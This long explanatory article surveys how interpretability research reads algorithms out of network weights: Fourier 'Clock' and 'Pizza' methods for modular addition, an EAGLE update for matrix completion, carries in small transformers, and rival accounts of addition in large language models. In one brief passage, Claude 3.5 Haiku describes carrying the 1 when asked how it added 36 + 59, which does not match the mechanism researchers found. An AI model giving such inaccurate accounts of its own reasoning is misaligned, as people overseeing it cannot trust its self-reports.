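Most of the successful programs copy, compare or count. Bracket matching is one of the more numerical examples. For brackets nested at most four deep, one head tallies the start marker, the opening brackets and the closing brackets with equal weight. Attention gives only proportions, but there is always exactly one start marker, so its share supplies the unit. After two opening brackets and one closing bracket, the tally is:

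```
start 1/4     opening 2/4     closing 1/4

another opening bracket is allowed if   opening − closing < 4 · start

1/4 < 1
```

The program that checks for an even number of a's relies on positions, which works because its strings contain only a's. The method found no program for tasks that require counting particular symbols in a mixed string and taking the remainder. These include computing the parity of a string of bits and recognizing a language in which the number of zeros minus the number of ones must be divisible by 3. Huang, Yang and colleagues had proved that parity has no program in the version of C-RASP they tested.

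Binary addition was the only ordinary arithmetic task among the 28. We can learn almost nothing about decompilation from the failure on this task, because the model itself got only 50% of sums right even at training lengths. The 2024 theory also gives reason to doubt that a larger model would have a short program that works at every length, because it proves that, in its idealised setting, no transformer of bounded size and precision can add arbitrarily long numbers.

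A larger model can still learn to add short numbers. Huang, Yang and colleagues trained models with 12 layers of 12 heads each on addition, and report that training accuracy often levelled off at around 99%. Counted as in the table above, the exact D-RASP translation of such a model would have about 6 × 10³² lines before pruning.

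## Reading algorithms from weights: modular addition and matrix completion

Huang and colleagues' method found no program for the parity of a string of bits (their sum modulo 2). Yet three years earlier, researchers had read an algorithm for modular addition from a transformer's weights by rewriting them in terms of sines and cosines. The weights of a transformer that fills in the hidden part of a matrix have since proved just as readable, without rewriting them in other coordinates.

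### Adding numbers as angles

In addition modulo 7, 3 + 5 gives 1. As in the angle format described earlier, we can space the numbers 0 to 6 evenly around a circle and add two numbers by adding their angles. A full turn leads back to the same point, so the final angle gives the remainder after dividing the sum by 7.

A network that stores cosines and sines needs two identities to combine the angles:

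```
cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β
sin(α + β) = sin α · cos β + cos α · sin β
```

| Number | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 154.3° | −0.901 | 0.434 |
| 5 | 257.1° | −0.223 | −0.975 |
| 3 + 5 | 411.4°, the same as 51.4° | 0.623 | 0.782 |

An angle of 51.4° stands for 1. The network chooses an answer by comparing the point at this angle with the point for every candidate c. The dot product of the two points is cos(2π(8 − c)/7), which equals 1 when c = 1. The next highest scores are about 0.62, for 0 and 2, because they are next to 1 on the circle.

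The numbers can also go round the circle in bigger steps. At frequency k, each unit is k sevenths of a turn, so at frequency 2 the neighbours of 1 are 4 and 5. Every frequency gives the right answer a score of 1 but favours different wrong answers, so adding the scores widens the gap:

| Candidate | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
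| 3 and 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 4 and 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

Using several frequencies matters more for larger moduli. Modulo 113, a single frequency gives the right answer a score of 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answers 0.998, so the network would need very large weights to separate them clearly. One trained model used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If these are weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores 2.6.

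### Evidence from the weights and from ablations

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained that model on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It is a one-layer transformer with four heads, 512 MLP neurons and no layer normalisation. It takes a, b and an equals sign as input and outputs its answer at the equals sign.

They applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, to the embedding matrix. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had much weight, and later parts of the model used five of them. The matrix that leads from the MLP neurons to the output scores consisted almost entirely of ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Each wave had a matching direction in the MLP's activations. Along one of these directions, Nanda and colleagues found:

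```
44.6·cos(w·a)·cos(w·b) − 43.6·sin(w·a)·sin(w·b)  ≈  44.1·cos(w·(a + b))

w = 2π·14/113
```

This is the identity for the cosine of a sum, with nearly equal coefficients. A single term of this kind explained 93% to 98% of the variance in each of the ten directions.

They then tested the account with ablations. Frequency 14 alone occupied 44 neurons, so removing single neurons would reveal little, and they mostly removed frequencies instead. Removing any of the five from the output scores raised the loss sharply, while removing any other did no harm. Their other tests gave the following results:

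| Change to the model | Effect on the loss (originally 0.00000024) |
|---|---|
| Replace 433 neurons with fitted formulas in sines and cosines | 3% higher |
| Keep only the terms for cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) in the MLP | 77% lower |
| Remove everything but the five frequencies from the output scores | 70% lower |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP's activations | 50% lower |
| Remove those ten directions | Rises to 5.27, worse than guessing |

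The evidence is strong because the same few frequencies appear in the weights, the activations and the ablations. But the reductions in loss also show that the formula leaves out some activity in the trained network that makes the network's scores slightly worse. A fully faithful description would have to include this activity.

The ablations also show when the algorithm appeared. The model fitted its training pairs within about 1,400 passes through the data, but its loss on the test pairs stayed high until about pass 9,400, a delay called grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured the loss with only the five frequencies kept, and it began to fall well before the full model improved on the test pairs. The circular algorithm was therefore forming while the model still relied on memorised answers. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, later removed the memorised part.

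### The Clock and the Pizza

Nanda and colleagues attributed the multiplications in the identities to attention and the MLP together. Zhong and colleagues examined this step more closely in models that add modulo 59. They called the algorithm above the Clock and argued that it needs attention to multiply, because attention weights that depend on one number can scale values that depend on the other. They also trained a model with constant attention, which can only add the two embeddings, and it also learned the task.

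They called the second model's algorithm the Pizza. It starts from the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle:

```
distance from the centre = |cos(w·(a − b)/2)|
direction                = w·(a + b)/2, or directly opposite
```

Doubling the midpoint's angle gives w·(a + b), even if the midpoint is on the opposite side of the centre, because doubling the extra half turn adds a full turn. For 3 and 5 modulo 7, the midpoint is 0.62 from the centre at 205.7°, and doubling the angle gives 411.4°, which again stands for 1. This calculation needs only absolute values, and two ReLUs can compute each one, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

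The two algorithms give the right answer different scores. In the Pizza, the score shrinks when the midpoint is close to the centre:

| Sum modulo 7 | Clock's score for 1 | Pizza's score for 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 + 5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 2 + 6 | 1 | 0.22 |

With an even modulus, the Pizza can fail completely. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8. The midpoint therefore can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. Using several frequencies helps here too, because numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another.

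Zhong and colleagues reduced each model's embeddings to single circles to test the formulas. In the constant-attention model, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the output scores, and the Clock formula about 75%. That model got 32.8% of sums right with one circle, failing at particular differences between a and b, and 91.4% right with three. The model with ordinary attention got every sum right with three circles, and its accuracy did not depend on the difference.

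### How a hidden layer multiplies

A network without attention can also produce the products in the identities. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, analysed a network that adds the two inputs' vectors and passes the result through a single hidden layer of 512 neurons, using a modulus of 23. After training, each neuron had one frequency w and one phase φ. Its input weight for the number a was proportional to cos(w·a + φ), and its output weight for the candidate answer c was proportional to cos(w·c + 2φ).

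The algebra is simplest if the neuron squares its input instead of applying a ReLU. Squaring a sum of two cosines produces their product, and the neuron's contribution to the score of c is proportional to:

```
cos²(w·(a − b)/2) · [ cos(w·(a + b − c))
                      + 2·cos(w·c + 2φ)
                      + cos(w·(a + b + c) + 4φ) ]
```

The first term in the brackets is the score we want. The other two depend on the neuron's phase, and they cancel across neurons that share a frequency if their phases are evenly spread. The factor in front is the square of the Pizza's factor, so the sum still has a systematic error. Even when every frequency is represented equally, the scores have smaller peaks at 2a and 2b. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the correct answer, 1, still has the highest relative score at 1.25, while 6 and 3 each score 0.375 and the rest score −0.5.

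He and colleagues also replaced the ReLU in the trained network with other functions, without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x| or x², but fell to about 4%, no better than guessing, with x or x³. Since ReLU(x) is half of x plus half of |x|, and the x parts cancel across neurons, only the |x| part matters. A formula search on a single neuron would return a ReLU, although the network's answers do not depend on that exact function.

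In the same network, the frequency a neuron ends up with depends on the size and phase of each frequency in its random starting weights. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports single frequencies and matching phases for a wider class of operations. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found that a network trained with a different learning rule also relied on a few frequencies. However, *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) showed that training one neuron on its own does not always produce a single frequency.

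### Whether the Clock and the Pizza differ in practice

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that networks do not naturally learn the Clock. In the Clock, attention completes the addition, so the inputs to the MLP neurons of one frequency should lie on a circle, whereas in the Pizza, attention only adds the embeddings, so these inputs should fill a disc. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' models and found a disc in both, with two dimensions explaining more than 99% of the variance.

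They then trained hundreds of networks and compared the phases with which neurons respond to a and b. The two kinds of attention gave nearly identical phase distributions. In a network that receives the two embeddings side by side, however, the neurons had separate phases for a and b, and their inputs formed a torus in four dimensions, which keeps the two angles separate. Adding the two circles' coordinates turns the torus into the disc.

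These results are good evidence that ordinary attention does not finish the addition before the MLP, but weaker evidence that the two models compute everything else in the same way. Zhong and colleagues' measurements of the output scores still differ between the models, and similar inputs to the MLP do not guarantee similar steps after it.

The scores alone do not identify the Clock either. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that ReLU neurons with independent random phases for a and b perform modular addition with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. The network has no attention to do the multiplying, but its average score still depends only on a + b − c, as in the Clock, because the random phases remove any dependence on a − b.

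### Proposals for a universal algorithm

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposes a more general description of all these networks, based on group representations. A representation assigns a matrix to each element of a group so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. For modular addition, the matrix for a is a rotation by the angle w·a, so the Fourier algorithm is a special case. The same idea applies to other operations, such as combining permutations or the symmetries of a polygon.

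The account fits some of these operations much better than others. In the models reported, it explained 95% to 98% of the variance in the output scores for addition modulo 113, but only 46% to 68% for the symmetries of a 59-sided polygon. For permutations, Stander and colleagues (2024) proposed a different algorithm based on cosets, which are equal-sized groups of elements. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that neither account had described. They used their combined explanation to prove at least 95% accuracy for 45% of their models on one permutation task.

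McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues proposed in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (May 2025) that all networks for modular addition approximate the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, there are 13 possibilities. If it leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, there are 7. Only the number 10 meets both conditions.

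A prime modulus has no smaller factors to divide by, so the networks use what McCracken and colleagues call approximate cosets. These are sets of numbers that are close together on a frequency's circle. The earlier table for 3 + 5 modulo 7 has three such sets, made up of the candidates with positive scores:

| Frequency | Candidates with positive scores |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 2 | 4, 1, 5 |
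| 3 | 3, 1, 6 |

Only 1 is in all three sets. A network adds the scores instead of intersecting the sets, but the effect is similar. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of random frequencies needed for a clear gap between right and wrong answers grows only logarithmically with the modulus. In Clock, Pizza and MLP networks, the number of learned frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve across a wide range of moduli.

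They compare their proposal to breadth-first search, which is the same algorithm whether a program stores its list of places to visit in a queue or a linked list. On this view, the Clock and the Pizza are two implementations of one algorithm. This is compatible with the distinction Zhong and colleagues draw, which is at a finer level. But someone writing a program that reproduces a particular network's scores has to know whether the network multiplies coordinates or takes absolute values of sums, which the universal description does not specify.

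### A transformer that completes a matrix

The second case has a simpler answer. Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, trained transformers to recover the hidden block D of a matrix:

```
Z = | A  C |
    | B  D |
```

The whole matrix had the same rank as A, meaning the same number of independent rows, so the visible blocks determine D. If A is invertible, D = B·A⁻¹·C. In the main experiments, A was 18 by 18 with rank 10, so the solution used a generalised inverse. D was 2 by 2, and the input had zeros in its place. Half of the training matrices also contained a little noise.

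Each row of Z is a token. The model has no embedding matrix, MLP or layer normalisation, and its attention is linear, which means that it has no softmax. One layer with one head computes:

```
Z′ = Z + mask(Z · W_QK · Zᵀ) · Z · W_VP

W_QK = W_Q·W_Kᵀ        W_VP = W_V·W_Pᵀ
```

The mask lets every row read only from the complete rows, which contain A and C. W_P is the output matrix.

Lutz and colleagues reduced the model from eight heads per layer to one, with little effect on its error. They then set small weights to zero and grouped the others into a few values. The two weight products were nearly diagonal:

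```
W_QK ≈ diag(α₁, …, α₁, 0, 0)
W_VP ≈ diag(α₂, …, α₂, α₃, α₃)
```

Three numbers therefore describe a layer whose two products have 800 entries. Multiplying out the blocks gives the update:

```
A′ = A + α₁α₂·A·Aᵀ·A        C′ = C + α₁α₃·A·Aᵀ·C
B′ = B + α₁α₂·B·Aᵀ·A        D′ = D + α₁α₃·B·Aᵀ·C
```

If we stack A on B and C on D, this becomes two lines, one for each stack. Both α₁α₂ and α₁α₃ are negative, so A, B and C shrink. The magnitudes of these products are about η/‖A‖² and γ/‖A‖², where η and γ are constants and ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. Lutz and colleagues call the method EAGLE, short for Emergent Algorithm for Global Low-rank Estimation.

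### One update by hand

Take a small matrix whose missing entry is 7:

```
A = | 2  0 |     B = (2, 3)     C = | 4 |
    | 0  1 |                        | 1 |

D = B·A⁻¹·C = 2·4/2 + 3·1/1 = 7
```

Here ‖A‖² = 4. With η = 1/3 and γ = 1, the values in the paper's convergence theorem, the first update is:

```
A′ = diag(2 − 8/12, 1 − 1/12)  = diag(1.33, 0.92)
B′ = (2 − 8/12, 3 − 3/12)      = (1.33, 2.75)
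C′ = (4 − 16/4, 1 − 1/4)       = (0, 0.75)
D′ = 0 + (2·2·4 + 3·1·1)/4     = 4.75
```

Repeating the update, with ‖A‖ recalculated each time, gives:

| Updates | Diagonal of A | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 1 | 4, 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.333, 0.917 | 0, 0.750 | 4.75 |
| 2 | 0.889, 0.772 | 0, 0.396 | 5.81 |
| 3 | 0.593, 0.578 | 0, 0.097 | 6.71 |
| 4 | 0.395, 0.395 | 0, 0.005 | 6.99 |
| 5 | 0.263, 0.263 | 0, 0.000 | 7.00 |

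At every step, the current blocks satisfy D + B·A⁻¹·C = 7. The update moves the answer from C into D, and it speeds up as the two entries of A become equal.

The paper is inconsistent about the sign of D. The proof adds to D, as above, while the pseudocode subtracts from it and would end at −7. The pseudocode matches the weights, because the same factor α₁α₃ multiplies the updates to C and D, and this factor has to be negative for C to shrink. Anyone running the update as written in the pseudocode has to reverse the sign of the result.

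The result also depends on the constants, which were η ≈ 1 and γ ≈ 1.9 in the trained models. With these values and ‖A‖² = 4, the first entry of A in the example becomes exactly 0 and the first entry of C becomes −3.6. No later update can change that entry of C, so the result is wrong. The trained models avoid this because their fixed weights use roughly the largest norm in a training batch of 1,024 matrices in place of ‖A‖. Most matrices have smaller norms, so the update shrinks them less. Lutz and colleagues saw occasional jumps in the training loss, typically when a matrix had an unusually large norm. The numerical method they analyse calculates ‖A‖ for each matrix, so it improves on what the transformer does.

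### How well the update matches the transformer

Lutz and colleagues compared the whole matrix Z, including every intermediate block, after each of four layers in the transformer and in the extracted algorithm. Averaged over ten training runs, the squared difference per entry was at most 0.00053. The match is less exact than it first appears, because a squared difference of that size means a typical difference of about 0.02, and most entries of the training matrices are well below 1.

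Two restricted architectures led to the same update. In one, each head had access to the data on only one of several simulated machines, and the extracted algorithm averaged the machines' updates to C and D. The architecture also allowed the machines to share A and B, but the trained model did not use this option. In the other, the query and key matrices had a rank of only 5, and the model applied the update to a compressed version of A and B that resembled a random projection. The largest squared differences were 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ with several machines and 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ with the low-rank matrices.

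### Gradient descent in context

Linear regression is a special case of this task in which the columns of A are example inputs, B holds their outputs, C is a new input and D is the prediction. Von Oswald and colleagues (2023) argued that transformers perform gradient descent when they solve such problems from examples in the prompt (in-context learning). Gradient descent would start with regression weights W = 0 and repeatedly adjust them to reduce the error between W·A and B.

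The first EAGLE update gives the same prediction as one step of gradient descent. In the example, both give 4.75, so we cannot tell the two apart using a one-layer model. They differ from the second step onward because gradient descent leaves A unchanged. With the same step size of ¼ throughout, gradient descent gives 5.31 after two steps and 6.29 after five, while EAGLE gives 5.81 and 7.00.

Von Oswald and colleagues had found the update that Lutz and colleagues call EAGLE in the case where D is a single number. They named it GD++ and interpreted it as gradient descent with preconditioning, which transforms the data to make the problem easier. Lutz and colleagues prefer to compare it with Newton–Schulz iteration. If η = 1/3 and we rescale A to have norm 1 before every step, its update becomes:

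```
A′ = ½·(3I − A·Aᵀ)·A
```

This classical iteration drives all the non-zero singular values of A towards 1. These values are the amounts by which A stretches vectors along its main directions. In the example, the ratio of the two singular values falls from 2 to 1.45, then to 1.15 and 1.03. The number of updates needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of the initial ratio. Fu and colleagues (2024) had also reported that transformers reach this faster, second-order convergence on in-context regression.

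Both interpretations give the same numerical predictions. Lutz and colleagues derive an equivalent version of EAGLE with explicit regression weights W, in which each step is a gradient step on the current A and B. They object to the gradient descent account because the trained transformer never stores such weights. Its residual stream contains only the four changing blocks, so no step operates on W. This is a fair reason to prefer their description of the mechanism, although the older gradient descent account explains equally well why the predictions improve.

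### Why these weights were readable

The coordinates for analyzing modular addition came from known mathematics. Adding a fixed number to an input rotates its point on every circle, so sines and cosines are the natural basis to try. The task is also small enough to test every possible pair of inputs. Even so, Nanda and colleagues report that the analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures are specific to this task.

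In matrix completion, the residual stream starts as the data itself, so the operands have known positions. The layers have no softmax or MLP, so each one only multiplies and adds matrices, and its nearly diagonal weights reduce it to a short formula. An ordinary transformer has neither of these advantages, and Lutz and colleagues leave open whether similar training would produce such an algorithm in non-linear settings.

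In *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, Mahajne and Moldwin (2026) limit the residual stream to two dimensions, which lets them plot every vector in it. Their model recalls the most recent even number whenever a plus sign appears. Vectors with hundreds of entries can't be plotted this way, so a researcher who doesn't know the relevant mathematics still has to find the right coordinates.

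## Ordinary addition in small models and in language models

Modular addition with one token per number has no carries. When a transformer adds longer numbers digit by digit, carries can make any digit of the answer depend on all the digits to its right. Researchers have worked out much of how small transformers handle carries. They have also studied addition in pretrained language models, but still disagree about what the operands are in those models.

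### Five-digit sums in one layer

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer with three attention heads on sums such as 54321 + 77779, with one token per digit. Training covered 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible questions, so the model can't rely on memorised answers. It writes the answer from left to right, so it can't use the usual method of starting with the units. It must output the first digit of the answer, always 0 or 1, immediately after reading the equals sign.

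For a digit in the middle of the answer, the model combines information about three columns:

- One head adds the two digits in that column and drops any carry, which gives one of ten results.
- Another head checks whether the next column to the right sums to 9, to 10 or more, or to neither.
- The remaining head checks whether the column after that sums to 10 or more.

This makes 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations. Quirke and Barez suggest that the MLP has memorised the right digit for each one, but they did not test this.

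Their ablations support the idea that the heads have separate roles. On sums without carries, mean ablation of the head that adds the digits raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while ablating either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08. Nothing the model computes before the equals sign affects the answer, so it does the whole addition in the last few steps.

### Why 445 + 555 is hard

A column that sums to 10 or more always produces a carry. A column that sums to 9 produces one only if it receives one. The one-layer model handles this case by looking one column further to the right, whereas correct addition may have to look all the way to the units:

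```
one-layer rule:  carry(i) = 1 if sum(i) ≥ 10, or if sum(i) = 9 and sum(i−1) ≥ 10
full rule:       carry(i) = 1 if sum(i) ≥ 10, or if sum(i) = 9 and carry(i−1) = 1

digit(i) = (sum(i) + carry(i−1)) mod 10
```

Here sum(i) is the sum of the two digits in column i, and column i − 1 is the one to its right. For 445 + 555, the rules give:

| Column | Digit sum | Carry, one-layer rule | Carry, full rule | Digit, one-layer rule | Correct digit |
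|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tens | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Thousands | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For 445 + 555, the one-layer rule gives 0000 instead of 1000. The thousands digit depends on a carry that starts in the units and passes through two columns whose digits sum to 9, but the rule for that digit looks only at the hundreds and tens. The rule works for 45 + 55, where the carry passes through only one such column. The model's loss is likewise low on sums like 45 + 55 and high on sums like 445 + 555.

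If every digit followed the one-layer rule, the model would get about 1.35% of random five-digit sums wrong. The later *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2025) reports an actual error rate of about 1%. The model may do slightly better because it treats the two leftmost digits differently, in a way Quirke and Barez did not work out.

### Carries that cascade

Quirke and colleagues then looked for a model without this weakness. The smallest design that got more than 99.999% of five-digit sums right had two layers with three heads each. The researchers also added rare cases, such as long cascades, to its training data.

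This model sorts each column into one of three types: a definite carry (10 or more), a possible carry (exactly 9) or no carry (8 or less). It does most of this while reading the second number. It then determines which possible carries are actual carries before it writes the first digit of the answer. Ablations showed that the model relies on 36 nodes, where a node is one head or MLP at one token position. The one-layer model uses 21.

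Quirke and colleagues describe carries as being settled in a chain from the units column leftward, as in the full rule above. But two layers can't work through a long chain one step at a time, because a layer can't use its own results from other positions. The model must reach the same carries in fewer steps. It could, for example, find the nearest column to the right that doesn't sum to 9 and check whether that column sums to 10 or more. The chain is therefore better evidence of which carries the model computes than of the order in which it computes them.

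Quirke and colleagues next trained 15 two-layer models on numbers of 5 to 15 digits, with various random seeds and optimisers, and found the same subtasks in all of them. For each subtask, they specified in advance which digits it reads, which answer digit it affects and what should happen when a node is ablated, then searched for nodes that fit. Like distributed alignment search, this method can only find what someone has proposed. But a proposal can fail the test, and they had already rejected two earlier hypotheses about the five-digit model.

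Models trained only on subtraction were less accurate. Quirke and colleagues got better results by copying the weights of an addition model into a new model and training it on 80% subtraction and 20% addition. Most of these models learned both operations almost perfectly, and they came to use some parts for both operations that had previously been used only for addition. Accuracy fell when the researchers repeatedly reset the copied parts to their original weights during training.

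A small model can also learn to carry when it multiplies. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small multiplication model explicitly represents the incoming carry when the numbers are written in a suitable format. The paper contrasts this with pretrained language models, where several studies have found no systematic carrying, and attributes the difference to training data that never required them to learn to carry.

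### One token for a whole number

The format of the numbers also differs. Llama 3 has a single token for every whole number up to 999, so it reads 36 as one symbol and can answer 95 in one step. It has to learn from its training data that 36 contains a 3 and a 6. Other models, such as Gemma 2, split numbers into digits.

*Convergent Evolution* found that even in models trained only on addition, the choice of tokens determines whether representations built from sines and cosines appear. When each sum is a single token, several strategies work, and the optimiser affects which representation a model learns. We should therefore not expect all language models to add in the same way.

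### Numbers as a line and four circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% of them right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%. They propose that these models represent a number a as a point on a helix, with one direction for its size and a circle for each of four periods:

```
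a,  cos(2πa/T),  sin(2πa/T)     for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100
```

They fitted a linear map from these nine quantities to the residual stream at the number's token. To test the fit, they ran GPT-J on a sum with a different first number, replaced the vector at that number's token with the fitted vector for a, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. The table gives the rise at the best layer.

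| Vector inserted | Rise in the right answer's score |
|---|---|
| The model's own vector for a | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The nine main directions of variation | 6.13 |
| Powers of a up to a⁹ | 3.09 |

The helix therefore keeps most of what GPT-J uses for addition, and the circles contribute more than the line. Shuffling the numbers before fitting removed the effect, so the helix's flexibility alone does not explain the result. But the helix did worse than the nine main directions on dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, so GPT-J's representation of numbers must contain something else that these tasks use.

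In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for both operands to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn that into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock, after the algorithm for modular addition. They suspect that the MLPs use the identities for the cosine and sine of a sum, but they could not isolate that step. They have much stronger evidence for how the model represents the operands and the result than for how it combines the operands. In Llama, the helix for the sum had less effect on the answer than in the other two models.

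### Thousands of small rules

A few months earlier, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two sizes of Llama 3, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* and reached a different conclusion. They plotted how strongly individual MLP neurons in the second half of each model responded to every pair of operands.

Many of the plots showed simple patterns. One neuron in Llama3-8B, for example, responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the answers in that range. Other neurons respond when an operand is even, or when it lies in a certain range. Each neuron slightly raises the scores of some answers, and the right answer gets the highest score because many neurons add to it. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics.

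About 200 neurons per layer were enough for each operation. Nikankin and colleagues assigned 91% of these neurons to at least one type of heuristic, counting a neuron as a match if its pattern overlapped with the expected one by more than 60%. When they removed all the neurons of one type, accuracy on sums that fitted the heuristic fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and accuracy on other sums fell less. Removing the neurons that matched a particular sum lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of other neurons.

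They also asked why the model makes mistakes. The sums it got wrong had more neurons with matching heuristics than the sums it got right, but these neurons raised the right answer's score slightly less in total. The difference is small, so the account explains the model's successes better than its failures.

Nikankin and colleagues checked whether Pythia-6.9B used some other method earlier in training, before it relied on the heuristics, and found no sign of one. In the earliest checkpoint they examined, at step 23,000 of 143,000, removing the matching neurons already ruined the model's answers.

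### A rough sum and an exact last digit

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller commercial language model, appears to split 36 + 59 into two parallel calculations. One estimates the sum as roughly 92 from the approximate sizes of the numbers. The other uses only the last digits, and one of its features acts like an entry in an addition table: a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

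This method needs no carry. Numbers with the same last digit are 10 apart, so the estimate only has to be within 5 of the true sum. Suppressing the feature for "ends in 6" changes the model's answer to 98, as if the last-digit calculation had added 9 and 9. However, suppressing "ends in 9" gives 91, while adding 6 and 6 would lead to 92. When asked how it got 95, the model describes the school method of carrying the 1, which doesn't match this method.

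### Separate digits

Llama 3 8B's mistakes suggest that it represents numbers in yet another format, with a separate code for each digit. When it adds several numbers, its wrong answers tend to share most of their digits with the right answer but differ from it substantially in value, such as 395 instead of 495. If the model stored only a number's size, noise should mostly produce answers that are slightly too high or too low.

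According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, earlier work had modelled numbers as circles in base 10, with limited evidence that the models use them. A circle for the tens digit has all the numbers from 30 to 39 at the same point, whereas the circle with period 100 has a separate point for each. Both formats use the circle with period 10 for the units digit.

### What the accounts disagree about

Each account names different operands for 36 + 59:

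| Account | Operands | How the model gets 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Line and circles | Sizes 36 and 59, and their positions on four circles | Adds the angles on each circle |
| Heuristics | Many separate facts, such as "the first number is even" | Adds up small contributions to each possible answer |
| Rough sum and last digit | About 36 and about 60; endings 6 and 9 | Picks the number near 92 that ends in 5 |
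| Separate digits | 3 and 6; 5 and 9 | Left open, since this account is about storage |

On the circles, the same sum looks like this:

| Period | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

The accounts overlap a great deal. The row for period 10 describes the last-digit calculation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the line and the circle with period 100 can supply the rough sum. Nikankin and colleagues classify a neuron that responds whenever the sum ends in 5 as a heuristic, and that neuron is also part of the calculation on the circle with period 10.

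The disagreement is about whether the neurons follow one common rule. If they do, a short program could replace thousands of neurons by finding the numbers' positions on a few circles, adding them, and reading off the answer. If the heuristics are unrelated, a faithful program would need a line for nearly every neuron. Some of the patterns favour the second view. For example, if a neuron responds only to results from 150 to 180, its response has sharp edges, which a few waves can only approximate. Nikankin and colleagues accept that sines and cosines play a part, but regard them as one piece of a larger mechanism.

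### Twenty-eight neurons in Llama

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., May 2026) found neurons that fit both descriptions. It began with questions such as "What month is six months after August?". Llama-3.1-8B adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later turns 14 into February. It does this rather than move six places round a circle, even though it represents the months on one.

Activation patching supports this. Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find the part of the residual stream that holds the result, then copied its contents from a question about months into an ordinary addition problem. In more than 60% of cases, the model then output the expected sum or that sum plus 100. For "twenty months after October", which the model gets wrong, the copied value was often 30, the correct sum, so in those cases the model adds correctly but fails to convert the sum into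 a month.

The addition depends heavily on the MLP in layer 18. The researchers could change either operand separately just before this MLP, at least in the questions about months, weekdays and hours, but mostly could not just after it. They then identified 28 of this MLP's neurons, about 0.2%, that write mainly to the part of the stream that holds the sum. These included nearly all the important neurons for months, weekdays and hours.

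Each of the 28 neurons responds periodically to the sum, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and writes to the circle with the same period. On each circle, the neurons' contributions add up to an arrow pointing to the answer. Removing the two neurons with period 2 moved probability from the right answer to neighbouring numbers of the wrong parity. For 36 + 59, those would be 94 and 96. As in modular addition, the extra circles help separate the right answer from its neighbours.

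The neurons may also supply the operation that was missing from Kantamneni and Tegmark's account. In Llama, each neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream:

```
activation = SiLU(g·h) × (u·h)
```

SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU, h is the MLP's input vector, and g and u are learned vectors. If g reads one operand and u the other, the activation contains a product of the two, as the identity for the cosine of a sum requires. About 17 of the 28 neurons work this way on the questions about months, weekdays and hours. But in ordinary addition, all 28 read both operands through both g and u, so they do not follow the identity step by step.

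Feucht and colleagues had to make the signals ten times as strong as normal to control the answer through the circles, so it is unclear how much of the normal signal travels by other routes. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a shorter account from Goodfire, where many of the researchers work, describes the team's story as compelling but incomplete.

### Carries as a running total

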